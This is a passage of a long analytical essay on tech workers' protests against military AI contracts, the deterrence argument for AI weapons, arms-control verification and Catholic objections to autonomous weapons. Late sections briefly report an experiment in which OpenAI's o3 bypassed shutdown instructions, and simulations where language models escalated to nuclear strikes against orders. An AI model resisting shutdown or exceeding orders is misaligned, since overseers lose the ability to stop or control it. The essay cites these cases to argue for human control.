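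Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids, resigned in October. She had stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). She also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel, and wrote in her farewell letter that she no longer expected the technology to have "a net positive impact on society". The Pentagon contract stayed in force, though *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC found several others at DeepMind who had recently resigned or were about to.

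### How far the comparison with Anthropic holds

In 2018 Google's employees opposed their own management over a whole project. They had to persuade only Pichai, and the matter ended when he gave in, because the Pentagon could criticize Google but did not try to punish it. In Anthropic's dispute, management opposed the Pentagon over two uses of a product it was otherwise glad to supply, and the Pentagon retaliated. To succeed in 2026, Google's employees had to win over their management, which would then have had to hold out against the Pentagon. Their success in 2018 is little evidence of whether management could have held out.

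The demands also differed. The Maven letter rejected all warfare technology and dismissed assurances about particular uses as too narrow. By that standard, Anthropic's contract, which allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, was unacceptable from the start. Some campaigners still take this view. Nicole Van Rooijen, who directs the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called Anthropic's limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". The April letter was closer to the Maven letter, while the February letter and Turner favored limits like Anthropic's.

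Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, saw the two cases differently as well. He wrote on 26 February that people might reasonably expect him to side with the Pentagon. "Yet I'm sympathetic to Anthropic's position," he continued. "More so than I was to Google's in 2018." *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Shanahan considered the red lines "reasonable" and noted that the government was already using Claude widely, including in classified settings. He thought Anthropic was "not trying to play cute" and that the Pentagon would leave everyone worse off by making the company a target.

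His opinion carries weight because he had good reason to resent a company that put conditions on its help. But the limit he defended was much narrower than the one the Maven protesters wanted. He argued that no large language model "in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous weapon, and that relying too heavily on such models at this stage was "a recipe for catastrophe". That is an engineering judgment about the models of early 2026, and better models could change it. The employees who wrote to Pichai in 2018 objected to building technology for war however well it worked.

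## Microsoft employees and military contracts

In February 2019, ten months after the Maven letter, a group of Microsoft employees objected to building a headset for the US Army, but the company went ahead. Five years later, other employees began a campaign against its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft eventually cut off some of the services they opposed, but it also fired several of the employees who had complained.

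### The HoloLens letter

HoloLens was Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, which laid computer graphics over the wearer's view. In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract for prototypes of a military version, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System. CNN (2019) reported that the Army wanted to add night vision, communication, targeting and threat recognition, so that squads would be "first to detect, decide, and engage". Soldiers would also train with the device, and Microsoft might eventually deliver more than 100,000 headsets. The headset was closer to decision support than to an autonomous weapon, since the soldier would still choose whom to shoot.

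The employees addressed their letter to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Brad Smith, its president. They wrote that the company had licensed technology to the military before but had "never crossed the line into weapons development". According to the full text in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*, they wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons of any kind, and publish a policy committing to this. They asked for an independent ethics board with the power to enforce the policy.

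Smith had promised the year before that employees with ethical objections to a project could move to other work. The signers replied that this helps only people who know what they are working on. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it would help people design buildings or learn surgery. By 2019 they had already done the work, so they could no longer refuse it.

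Axios (2019) reported that more than 50 people, all anonymous, were behind the letter at first. The organizers soon told CNN that more than 100 had signed, and Nexa's *Nadella*, a mailing-list copy of a news report, gives a figure of about 250. Even the highest count is only about one in 500 of the more than 130,000 employees Microsoft had at the time.

Nadella responded within days, telling CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He promised to keep talking with employees, but Microsoft kept the contract and met neither of the other demands.

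In 2021 the Army signed a deal with Microsoft to produce the headset, worth up to about $22 billion over ten years, but soldiers who tested it complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut the funding. In 2025 Anduril, a weapons startup, took over the program, and Microsoft stayed on as its cloud supplier. Microsoft stopped making the headset six years after the letter, apparently for technical and commercial reasons.

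### The campaign over Israel

Sarah Lazare described the later campaign in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an article published in In These Times on 8 July 2026, eight days after the release of the Anthropic emails. The article mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon but not the emails. It covers the tech industry's military work in general, and many of its examples concern Israel.

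One of the people she interviewed, Hossam Nasr, joined Microsoft in 2021, thinking it was "one of the lesser evil big tech companies". He worked on Azure, its cloud service, and did not know that the Israeli military was using Azure in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. When he found out, he helped start the group No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 he and a colleague, Abdo Mohamed, organized a vigil on the Microsoft campus for Palestinians killed in the war. Microsoft fired both of them by phone. Nasr told Lazare the call came the next day, but O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* that it came the same evening, several hours after the event.

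The protests became more disruptive in 2025. Two employees shouted down an event with Nadella and Bill Gates and lost their jobs soon afterward, according to the Daily Herald. In August, current and former workers and local activists set up a camp at the company's headquarters. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that they also held a sit-in in Smith's office and paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes. The New Arab counted a dozen Microsoft employees fired or arrested by late September.

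In May 2025 Microsoft published the results of a first review of its own conduct, which it had begun partly because of employees' concerns. Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business wrote that the review had cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

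On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The investigators examined Microsoft's business records but not the Israeli ministry's files. They found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by the unit. Lazare identifies it as Unit 8200, which handles intelligence and surveillance.

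### Lazare on the power of tech workers

Lazare argues that the big technology companies are a weapons industry, and that their employees can obstruct it from inside. She cites a report by the anthropologist Roberto González, who found that the top five military and intelligence contracts with major tech companies from 2019 to 2022 were worth more than $62 billion. She admits that the protesters are a small fraction of the workforce, but says tech has more internal protest than any other part of the American war industry.

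Some of the organizers Lazare interviewed take Polaroid as their model. In 1970 a few Black employees there learned that the South African government was using the company's equipment to make the passbooks that enforced apartheid, and they organized a boycott. In 1971 Polaroid promised that its distributors would pay non-white workers well, which the boycott's organizers dismissed as public relations. The company left South Africa only in 1977, after The Boston Globe revealed that it was still selling to the government. The example supports Lazare's claim that a handful of workers can start something large, but the campaign took seven years and needed a newspaper's help.

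She is less hopeful about job security. The article's subtitle is a question about whether an "increasingly precarious tech workforce" can resist. A company that is laying off thousands of people can drop an organizer without giving a reason. One worker at Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, had lost their job in a wave of layoffs a week before talking to Lazare and did not know whether activism had played a part. Some employees also risk deportation if they are fired. Mohamed, who is Egyptian, had two months to find an employer who would take over his work visa, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft fires employees over vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*. He told Lazare that the industry also depends on contractors who cannot get sick leave and on people abroad who label data for less than a dollar a day.

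The Daily Herald attributed the companies' harder line on protest partly to the weaker job market. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found that the number peaked in the late 2010s. It concluded that successful actions had become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and now write contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from staff. Such contracts would weaken even workers with secure jobs, so job insecurity is only part of the explanation. The HoloLens signers also hid their names in 2019, when a good engineer could easily find another job.

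The organizers disagree about what to do. Nasr wants a union with majority support eventually but thinks the war is too urgent to wait for one. Gabi Schubiner, a former Google employee who organizes with a sister group, No Tech for Apartheid, thinks outside pressure can win some concessions, but that organizers need a large base of workers able to withhold their labor to end the largest cloud contracts. Nobody has tried that yet at either company on a scale that would test the idea.

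Microsoft told Lazare that it respects employees' right to express their views as long as they follow company policies and do not disrupt business.

### What the protests achieved

An employee protest can end a contract, change a company's policy, or merely delay or publicize the work. The HoloLens letter only publicized the work. The campaign over Israel achieved more, although how much credit it deserves is uncertain.

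Microsoft's September decision did not end its relationship with the Israeli military. No Azure for Apartheid called the decision "insufficient" because it affected only some services to one unit. Still, IHRB thought it was perhaps the first time since the war began that a major American tech company had revoked the Israeli army's access to any product. The practical effect may have been small. Microsoft wrote in its final report, the June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that the ministry had apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Similarly, Amazon and Microsoft took over the Maven work that Google gave up.

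Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the company mostly changed how it checks for violations. It committed to stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and to further reviews when circumstances change. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through an internal portal. The HoloLens signers had asked for an outside board with enforcement powers, but Microsoft still decides what to do with a complaint. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the military data itself, and that the report did not mention staff departures from Microsoft's Israeli office.

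The most senior of those who left was Alon Haimovich, the head of the office. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) announced that he would step down on 31 May for a new career in technology. Lazare writes that Microsoft fired him. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after an internal investigation into the office's dealings with the defense ministry, and that Microsoft France now manages the office. No Azure for Apartheid attributed his departure to its "relentless pressure" but accused Microsoft of making him a scapegoat. Nasr maintains that top executives knew about the work and approved it.

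Nasr also told KIRO 7 that the September cutoff was "validation that direct action works". The timing only partly supports this. Microsoft had opened the second review before the August encampment and sit-in, and Smith thanked The Guardian in his message to staff without mentioning the protests. He wrote that the newspaper had relied partly on sources outside the company. IPJC (2026), a faith-based center in Seattle, similarly noted in a shareholder proposal that The Guardian had found the misuse when Microsoft's own checks had not. IHRB adds that the servers were in Europe, where the company risked trouble under EU law.

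Employees had been raising the subject for more than a year before The Guardian's article, and their complaints helped bring about the first review. The protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the newspaper's evidence, but without that evidence, Microsoft's May 2025 finding would probably have stood.

Microsoft could enforce its terms because the unit's data was in Microsoft's own data centers, whereas Anthropic had no means of switching off Claude on a Pentagon system. But Microsoft did cut off a military customer in wartime because it objected to how the customer was using its product, which is what Emil Michael feared Anthropic would do.

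### Whether employees have a mandate

In a second answer to the HoloLens letter, Nadella told CNN that the decision was not about "50 people or 100 people", or even 100,000, but about being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy. Voters choose the government that is responsible for defense, and they can remove it if it does badly. The signers called themselves "a global coalition", so some of them probably could not even vote in the country whose army they wanted Microsoft to turn away. If a few hundred employees could stop a weapons program, they would have a power over national defense that no voter had given them, and the soldiers who might need the equipment would have no say.

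Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019) responded that scientists must consider how a government may use their work, even when that government is a democracy. Its main example is Robert Oppenheimer, who convinced doubtful scientists on the atomic bomb project that the bomb's use was not for them to decide, and who later felt deep remorse. The article also objects to Nadella's word "withhold", since the Army was asking Microsoft to develop something new, not hand over a finished product. It does not conclude that the headset was wrong, and allows that the device might help soldiers tell civilians from combatants and that Microsoft might have decided, after proper reflection, that the benefits outweighed the harms.

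Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish refusing to do military work from stopping the company from doing it. Nobody is obliged to build weapons, and an engineer needs no mandate to decline, just as nobody needs one to decide not to enlist. Smith accepted this when he offered to move people to other projects. On 1 July, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200, which he was entitled to do.

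The HoloLens signers went further and asked Microsoft to leave weapons work altogether, which would also have ended it for colleagues who were happy to do it. Nadella's objection has more force here, but the signers were only petitioning, and management was free to refuse, as it did. The objection would be stronger against the kind of mass refusal Schubiner hopes for, which might deprive a military of something it could not easily get elsewhere. Even then, the workers would be declining to sell their own labor, and a government that needed the product could look for other people to make it.

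Microsoft has also stopped acting on the broad version of Nadella's principle. In 2025 it withheld technology from the military of Israel, which elects its government. Smith told staff that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. What employees may refuse is a separate question from whether a company should have that freedom when the customer is its own country's military.

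Employees also need to know what their work is for before they can refuse it, as the HoloLens signers had pointed out. Shaad Hussain joined Cisco to work on a product he understood to be for hospitals and universities. He later learned that the company supplied the Israeli military, and Cisco fired him after he confronted its chief executive at a conference. When he talked to Lazare, he still did not know whether the Israeli military used the product he had worked on.

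## The argument that the United States must build AI weapons first

Critics of the employee protests often reply that America's rivals will build AI weapons whether or not American engineers help. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, made this case in April 2026 when it posted a 22-point summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. Palantir assumed that somebody would build AI weapons and said the question was "who will build them and for what purpose", according to DW. Fortune reported that Karp and his co-author wanted American companies to stand up to protesters, because adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". Palantir sells the kind of software it calls essential, but people with no such stake make the same argument, so the argument needs an answer on its merits.

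The race was already official policy. In January, Hegseth had announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", as Peter Quaranto noted in an article proposing alternatives to the arms race.

On 13 July the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a long defense of racing. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg wrote it in response to China's proposals for international rules on AI, and they do not discuss the Anthropic emails. Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, so he knows an industry that their proposals would affect. They disclose that Claude wrote most of their section on the current state of AI.

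### Three premises and a conclusion

At full strength, the argument goes like this:

1. America's adversaries, above all China and Russia, will build AI weapons whatever the United States does.
2. When two forces are otherwise well matched, the one that finds and hits its targets faster will usually win, and AI makes a force faster.
3. Governments attack when they expect to win at a bearable cost, so weakness invites attack.
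4. Therefore, if the United States alone holds back, war becomes more likely, and an American defeat becomes more likely if war comes.

The prediction about adversaries is the best supported of these. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the Army War College, defended it in 2024 in the college's online journal, War Room. They use the term "empowered military AI" for a system that makes lethal decisions independently, and they give three reasons why Russia and China would want one. Both countries have falling birth rates and may run short of soldiers. Their rulers have to worry about coups, and autonomous weapons would make them less dependent on troops who might turn against them. Both governments also fear the United States.

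American restraint would not change birth rates or prevent coups, so the prediction does not depend on what Washington does. But American weapons add to the fear of the United States. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, others feel threatened and arm in turn, and all end up less secure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) credits John Herz with the term and Robert Jervis with the best-known analysis of it, published in 1978. Small Wars Journal (2026) links such a spiral to the $18 billion that the United States put into automated weapons from 2016 to 2020. Emil Michael's remark to Amodei that the military saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons makes the problem harder. If the Pentagon cannot separate the two, Beijing has little reason to believe that American AI weapons are only for defense.

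Hill and Gerras also expect future battles to move too fast for people to approve each decision. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." For example, if a hundred attack drones reach a base within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only twelve shots in that time.

However, winning an exchange of fire does not guarantee winning the war. Arquilla (2026) argued in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that American air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI. A country with better targeting software may also run out of missiles. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects AI to reorder military power but thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defense industries.

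Dodge and Hochberg support the claim about weakness with the history of the 1930s, when the democracies knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did not enforce it or arm themselves sufficiently. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes the same point about the present. He told CBS News, in *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, that the United States should arm its allies until they are "prickly porcupines that nobody wants to step on".

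A weapon deters only if the other side knows about it. Jacob Scott, an Army chaplain, wrote in War Room around 2019 that deterrence requires the means to attack, the will to use them, and clear communication of that will. An adversary can photograph an aircraft carrier but cannot see how good a targeting model is. Two governments could each believe they have the better software and therefore expect to win.

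The same weapons also make attacking less risky. Luckey likes the idea of one person commanding a hundred aircraft because it puts fewer American lives at risk. But a government that risks no pilots has less reason to hesitate before starting a war, and this applies to China as much as to the United States. AI weapons therefore discourage attacks overall only if they help the defender more than the attacker, which nobody has shown.

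The argument also goes further than its premises, which imply that the United States must not fall far behind, not that it must be first. A lead may not last long, because rivals can train their own models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. Elbaum (2026) warned in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries could copy the models the Pentagon relies on without breaking into its systems. Dodge and Hochberg agree that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did something like this. They conclude that the United States should restrict access to its chips and models and build "as quickly as possible". But they also think China is behind in both models and hardware, and a country that is ahead has at least some time for testing.

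### The moral case for smarter weapons

The deterrence argument is about prudence and leaves open whether such weapons are morally acceptable. Robert Maginnis, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, took up part of that question on 2 June in The Washington Stand's *Pope Leo Is Wrong about Just War* (2026). He was responding to the Pope's May encyclical, which called just war theory "outdated". Maginnis is a senior fellow at the Family Research Council, the conservative Christian group that publishes The Washington Stand, and has written several books on AI and war, including one that was due out in July.

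Maginnis argues that each test in just war theory makes a war harder to justify. He grants that governments have abused the theory for centuries, but says they should therefore apply it more strictly, just as people keep contract law even though some break contracts. The Pope recommended dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness instead. Maginnis replies that the theory already requires governments to try peaceful remedies before fighting, and that someone still has to decide what to do when those remedies fail. Without the theory, he says, people would have no widely understood way to distinguish Ukraine's defense from Russia's invasion.

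This gives the deterrence argument a moral basis. If a government sometimes has a duty to protect the innocent by force, it presumably has a duty to keep the means to do so. But the disagreement with the Pope is smaller than the article's title suggests, because Maginnis notes that the encyclical accepts "legitimate defense" in a footnote. A duty of defense also does not determine which weapons a government should buy.

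Luckey also argues that AI weapons are morally better than the alternatives. In the CBS News interview, he said there was "no moral high ground" in making a land mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor. In his view, the choice is between "smart weapons and dumb weapons", and having no weapons is not an option. He repeated the point on Fox News in December 2025, this time about "inferior technology" in general, according to *Anduril's Palmer Luckey makes an ethical case for using AI in war* (2025). Luckey has a financial interest in this argument, since Anduril expected at the time of the CBS interview to have won more than $6 billion in government contracts by the end of the year.

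Luckey is right about the land mine. A mine is already a crude autonomous weapon that explodes under whoever sets it off, without anyone approving the attack. One that could recognize a school bus would be less indiscriminate. But the comparison does not apply to a drone with a human operator, who can already tell a bus from a tank. Making that drone autonomous would replace the operator's judgment with software, which would spare more civilians only if the software were better than the operator. Luckey's argument is therefore strongest for weapons that are already indiscriminate, and he needs more evidence for the rest.

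In *Who Bears the Sword*, the Christian blogger pastormiles called Luckey "mostly right" but raised two more objections. One was that more than 160 countries responded to the indiscriminate land mine by banning it in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, so for them the alternative to a dumb mine was no mine at all. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined, so the treaty is weak evidence that the strongest military powers would give up a weapon they consider useful.

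He also distinguished between a weapon that can discriminate and one that actually does. Peter Asaro, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had made a similar point about Anduril's products several years before. "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" he asked in a CNN Business interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act*. The error rate matters a great deal where most of the traffic is civilian. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks pass a smart mine that identifies 99 percent of each correctly. It will attack about 10 tanks and about 10 civilian vehicles. Luckey could fairly say that this is far better than a mine that attacks everything. But about half of the vehicles it attacks are still civilian, which most people would not expect from a weapon that is right 99 percent of the time.

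The number of strikes matters too. If a smart weapon kills half as many civilians per strike as an older one, but the military carries out three times as many strikes because they have become easier, more civilians will die. Supporters of precise weapons usually compare individual strikes, but they should compare whole campaigns.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Charles Camosy, who opposes autonomous weapons, describes his opponents' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (Camosy, 2026) presents their argument that if the United States does not develop the technology, it will let Russia, China and perhaps terrorists take the lead.

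*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes one about these weapons. A defense minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while a rival makes the same choice. A country that deploys alone gains a decisive edge in the air, but if both deploy, they pay for an arms race and face a constant risk that a weapon will misfire.

The table below puts illustrative numbers on such a choice. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for the rival.

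| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the United States gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by building, so it should build. If the rival builds, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building, so it should still build. Building is better in both cases, so the United States does not need to predict what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Hill and Gerras presumably have something like this in mind when they write that "simple game theory" suggests Russia and China will feel compelled to develop these systems.

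The result depends on what we assume governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's:

U = m(own) − ψ · m(rival)

The positive multiplier ψ measures the rivalry between the two countries. In the formula, a country that slows down to make its systems safer reduces its own capability but not its rival's, so its security falls. Because the formula has no term for safety, a country could never gain by pausing. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, whereas AI escaping human control is a future one. Governments may well think this way, but that does not show they would be right to ignore accidents. A government that counted the harm from its own weapons misfiring might reach a different result.

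### What verification would have to supply

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the winner of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might lose control of the AI, which would make winning worse than mutual restraint. The race then becomes a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This argument is weaker for drones. A drone that malfunctions can kill people, but it probably won't destroy the country that launched it, so a government could still be tempted to build drones while its rival held back.

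Inspections could remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose inspectors have a 75 percent chance of discovering cheating early enough for the other side to catch up. A cheater who is discovered ends up in an arms race and gets 1, while one who escapes notice gets 5. The average payoff from cheating is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, which is less than the 3 each side gets from mutual restraint. Neither side gains by cheating, so the agreement is stable.

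Mutual building is also stable. If the rival is certain to build, the United States still does slightly better by building too, with a payoff of 1 rather than an average of 0.75. Inspections therefore make restraint possible but don't guarantee it, because each side needs some confidence that the other will restrain. In this example, the United States does better on average by restraining if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the rival will do the same. The threshold is low because inspections also protect the side that keeps its word.

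With these payoffs, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a cheater. They also need to catch it early, because if the cheater keeps most of its advantage after discovery, say 4 of the 5 points, cheating is still the better choice even when discovery is certain. Inspectors of AI weapons would therefore need something to measure and enough access to measure it in time. Each country would also want to protect its military secrets, and somebody would have to respond to any violation the inspectors found.

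*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of a US national laboratory, favors arms control but acknowledges that nobody has a test for AI comparable to those used on nuclear weapons. The paper describes how inspectors enforcing the INF Treaty distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside, by detecting neutrons from the warheads. A drone that waits for human approval and one that does not may differ only in a software setting, which a government could change soon after the inspectors left.

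Dodge and Hochberg think verification is almost impossible. They say the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". The record on biological weapons, which also rely on technology with many civilian uses, supports them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that countries have notoriously violated it. The treaty on chemical weapons allows members to demand inspections at short notice, but none had taken place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state trying to cheat on an AI agreement might spend billions of dollars on defeating the inspectors.

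Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with substantial preparation, verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as verifying limits on nuclear weapons. Governments would need a way to check AI chips without learning their users' secrets, and would have to start with an incomplete system that they could expand later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building the means of verification into data-center chips. A country that stopped complying would know that others could retaliate by doing the same, the same threat that makes cheating unattractive in the example above.

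Dodge and Hochberg partly rely on the same facts as Baker. They say nobody can inspect or cap computing power, but they also want to keep advanced chips away from China, which requires governments to know where the chips go. They could reply that imperfect export controls still slow a rival down, while a treaty that one side evades leaves the other vulnerable. They also describe poor enforcement of the current controls. In one case, Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted chips.

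A more serious problem is that Baker's approach applies to AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, while a finished drone can run on far fewer. Inspectors might one day verify a limit on the training of large military models, but they would have much more trouble verifying a promise that a human will approve each attack. Until someone solves that problem, the first set of payoffs is probably more realistic for autonomous weapons, which is a point in favor of building them.

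Hill and Gerras overstate their case, though, when they say that moral objections have "a dismal record" of preventing terrible weapons. Scott, who also thinks the United States should prepare for autonomous weapons, lists chemical weapons, napalm and flamethrowers as technologies that militaries have voluntarily withheld. The nuclear treaties limited missile defenses and warheads and eliminated a whole class of missiles. Hill and Gerras have stronger evidence for their claim that states govern weapons better once both sides have them, since the nuclear treaties fit that pattern. They want the United States to negotiate limits with its adversaries while it builds, because "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms." Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to build these weapons, but they regard such negotiations as a diversion at best.

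### From building to using without approval

Nothing in the premises implies that a weapon should attack without human approval. That conclusion follows only if waiting for a person would do more harm than the mistakes the person prevents. This is plausible for a gun defending a ship against incoming missiles, but much less plausible when officers have spent two days planning an attack on a building. Waiting another minute for someone to check whether the building is a school would not make that attack less effective. The need for speed varies from one attack to the next, so it cannot justify removing human approval from all of them.

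Even Kendall did not want to remove people altogether. In the passage that Hill and Gerras quote, he allows for human supervision of the AI, known as having a human on the loop. Anduril's position is similar, and Luckey told CBS News that all its weapons have a "kill switch". But he also described a submarine that could carry out a months-long mission without communicating with anyone, and an operator could not stop it while it was out of contact.

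Hill and Gerras want AI that makes lethal decisions independently, but only if it first beats human experts in rigorous tests that simulate complex battles. In their words, it must "be better than the best." They accept that researchers might spend decades and hundreds of billions of dollars and still fail, so they are arguing for an effort to find out whether such a system can work. A military that followed their advice would keep requiring human approval until a system had passed the tests.

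Racing makes it harder to hold to that condition. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by scholars at the National Defense University, says that pressure to adopt AI quickly for deterrence can make military organizations less willing to evaluate it deeply. In September 2026, The Cipher Brief's *The AI We Cannot Deploy* criticized the United States for buying AI capabilities on a huge scale without writing the doctrine for using them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a May 2025 experiment in which researchers told several AI models to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 bypassed the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Newer models may behave differently, but if anything, the experiment supports keeping a person in control of the weapon, which makes it odd evidence for going as fast as possible.

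An autonomous weapon could also start the war it was supposed to deter. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz, who retell the story, also cite simulations from 2024 and 2025 in which language models acting for governments sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes, in some cases against orders. Those models are now old, and the simulations were only games. But when both sides use autonomous weapons, one machine's mistake can provoke the other's response, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the violence could escalate before people can intervene.

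For this reason, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might want its adversaries to keep people in control of their weapons. A government has little to gain when a weapon fires by mistake, whether it is a rival's or its own. Where an error could start a major war, the payoffs are closer to those of a trust dilemma, though for ordinary drones they may still be those of a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides could agree to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons while competing over nearly everything else.

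Maginnis shows that a person can accept the deterrence argument and still insist on human control. In April, his *We could win the AI war and still lose all of our freedoms* asked Congress for binding rules on AI, "not to slow the race" but to preserve what was worth winning. In his reply to the Pope, he agreed that decisions about life and death should stay in human hands. He wrote that "no algorithm faces a court-martial" and concluded that people must never surrender their accountability to a machine. Scott would answer that people keep their accountability, because the commander who chooses to use an autonomous weapon is accountable for what it does. That may settle whom to punish, but the commander still did not judge whether the vehicle the weapon attacked was a tank or a bus.

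The deterrence argument is therefore stronger against the Maven protesters than against Anthropic. If every American company had refused to build any technology for war, as the protesters wanted Google to do, the country would have fallen behind its rivals. Anthropic's refusal was much narrower. To show that its red line on autonomous weapons endangered the country, critics would need evidence that Claude could operate such weapons reliably and that the military could not wait for human approval.

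## A Catholic security scholar's case for military AI with limits

Craig Douglas Albert accepts much of the deterrence argument but would forbid weapons that attack without human approval. He explained why in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026), which the national security website War on the Rocks published on 6 July. Albert directs graduate programs in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in Georgia. He converted to Catholicism more than twenty years ago and once considered becoming a priest. He wrote the article because his work had put him at odds with *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which the Vatican released on 25 May.

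Albert's article appeared six days after the release of the Anthropic emails but mentions neither the emails nor the company. On 14 July he discussed the article on a War on the Rocks podcast with Nicole Wiley, another Catholic who works in national security. The episode notes for *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI* (Albert and Wiley, 2026) do not mention Anthropic either. Other Catholics did discuss the Anthropic case, including a moral theologian who answered questions about it for Catholic University of America. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026) notes that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah took part in the encyclical's launch at the Vatican.

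### What the encyclical says about AI weapons

One of Leo's objections is that AI weapons make war easier to start. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, writes that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, which violates the principle that force should be a last resort. The US bishops (USCCB) explain why in a two-page summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*. They welcome lower risks to soldiers, but fear that removing people from the fighting creates an illusion that war involves little loss, so leaders will choose it more readily.

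Leo also objects to letting a machine decide whom to kill. Moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation", he writes, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person. People therefore may not "entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". His objection would hold however reliable the software became, even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. It differs from Anthropic's objection, that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which a better model could meet.

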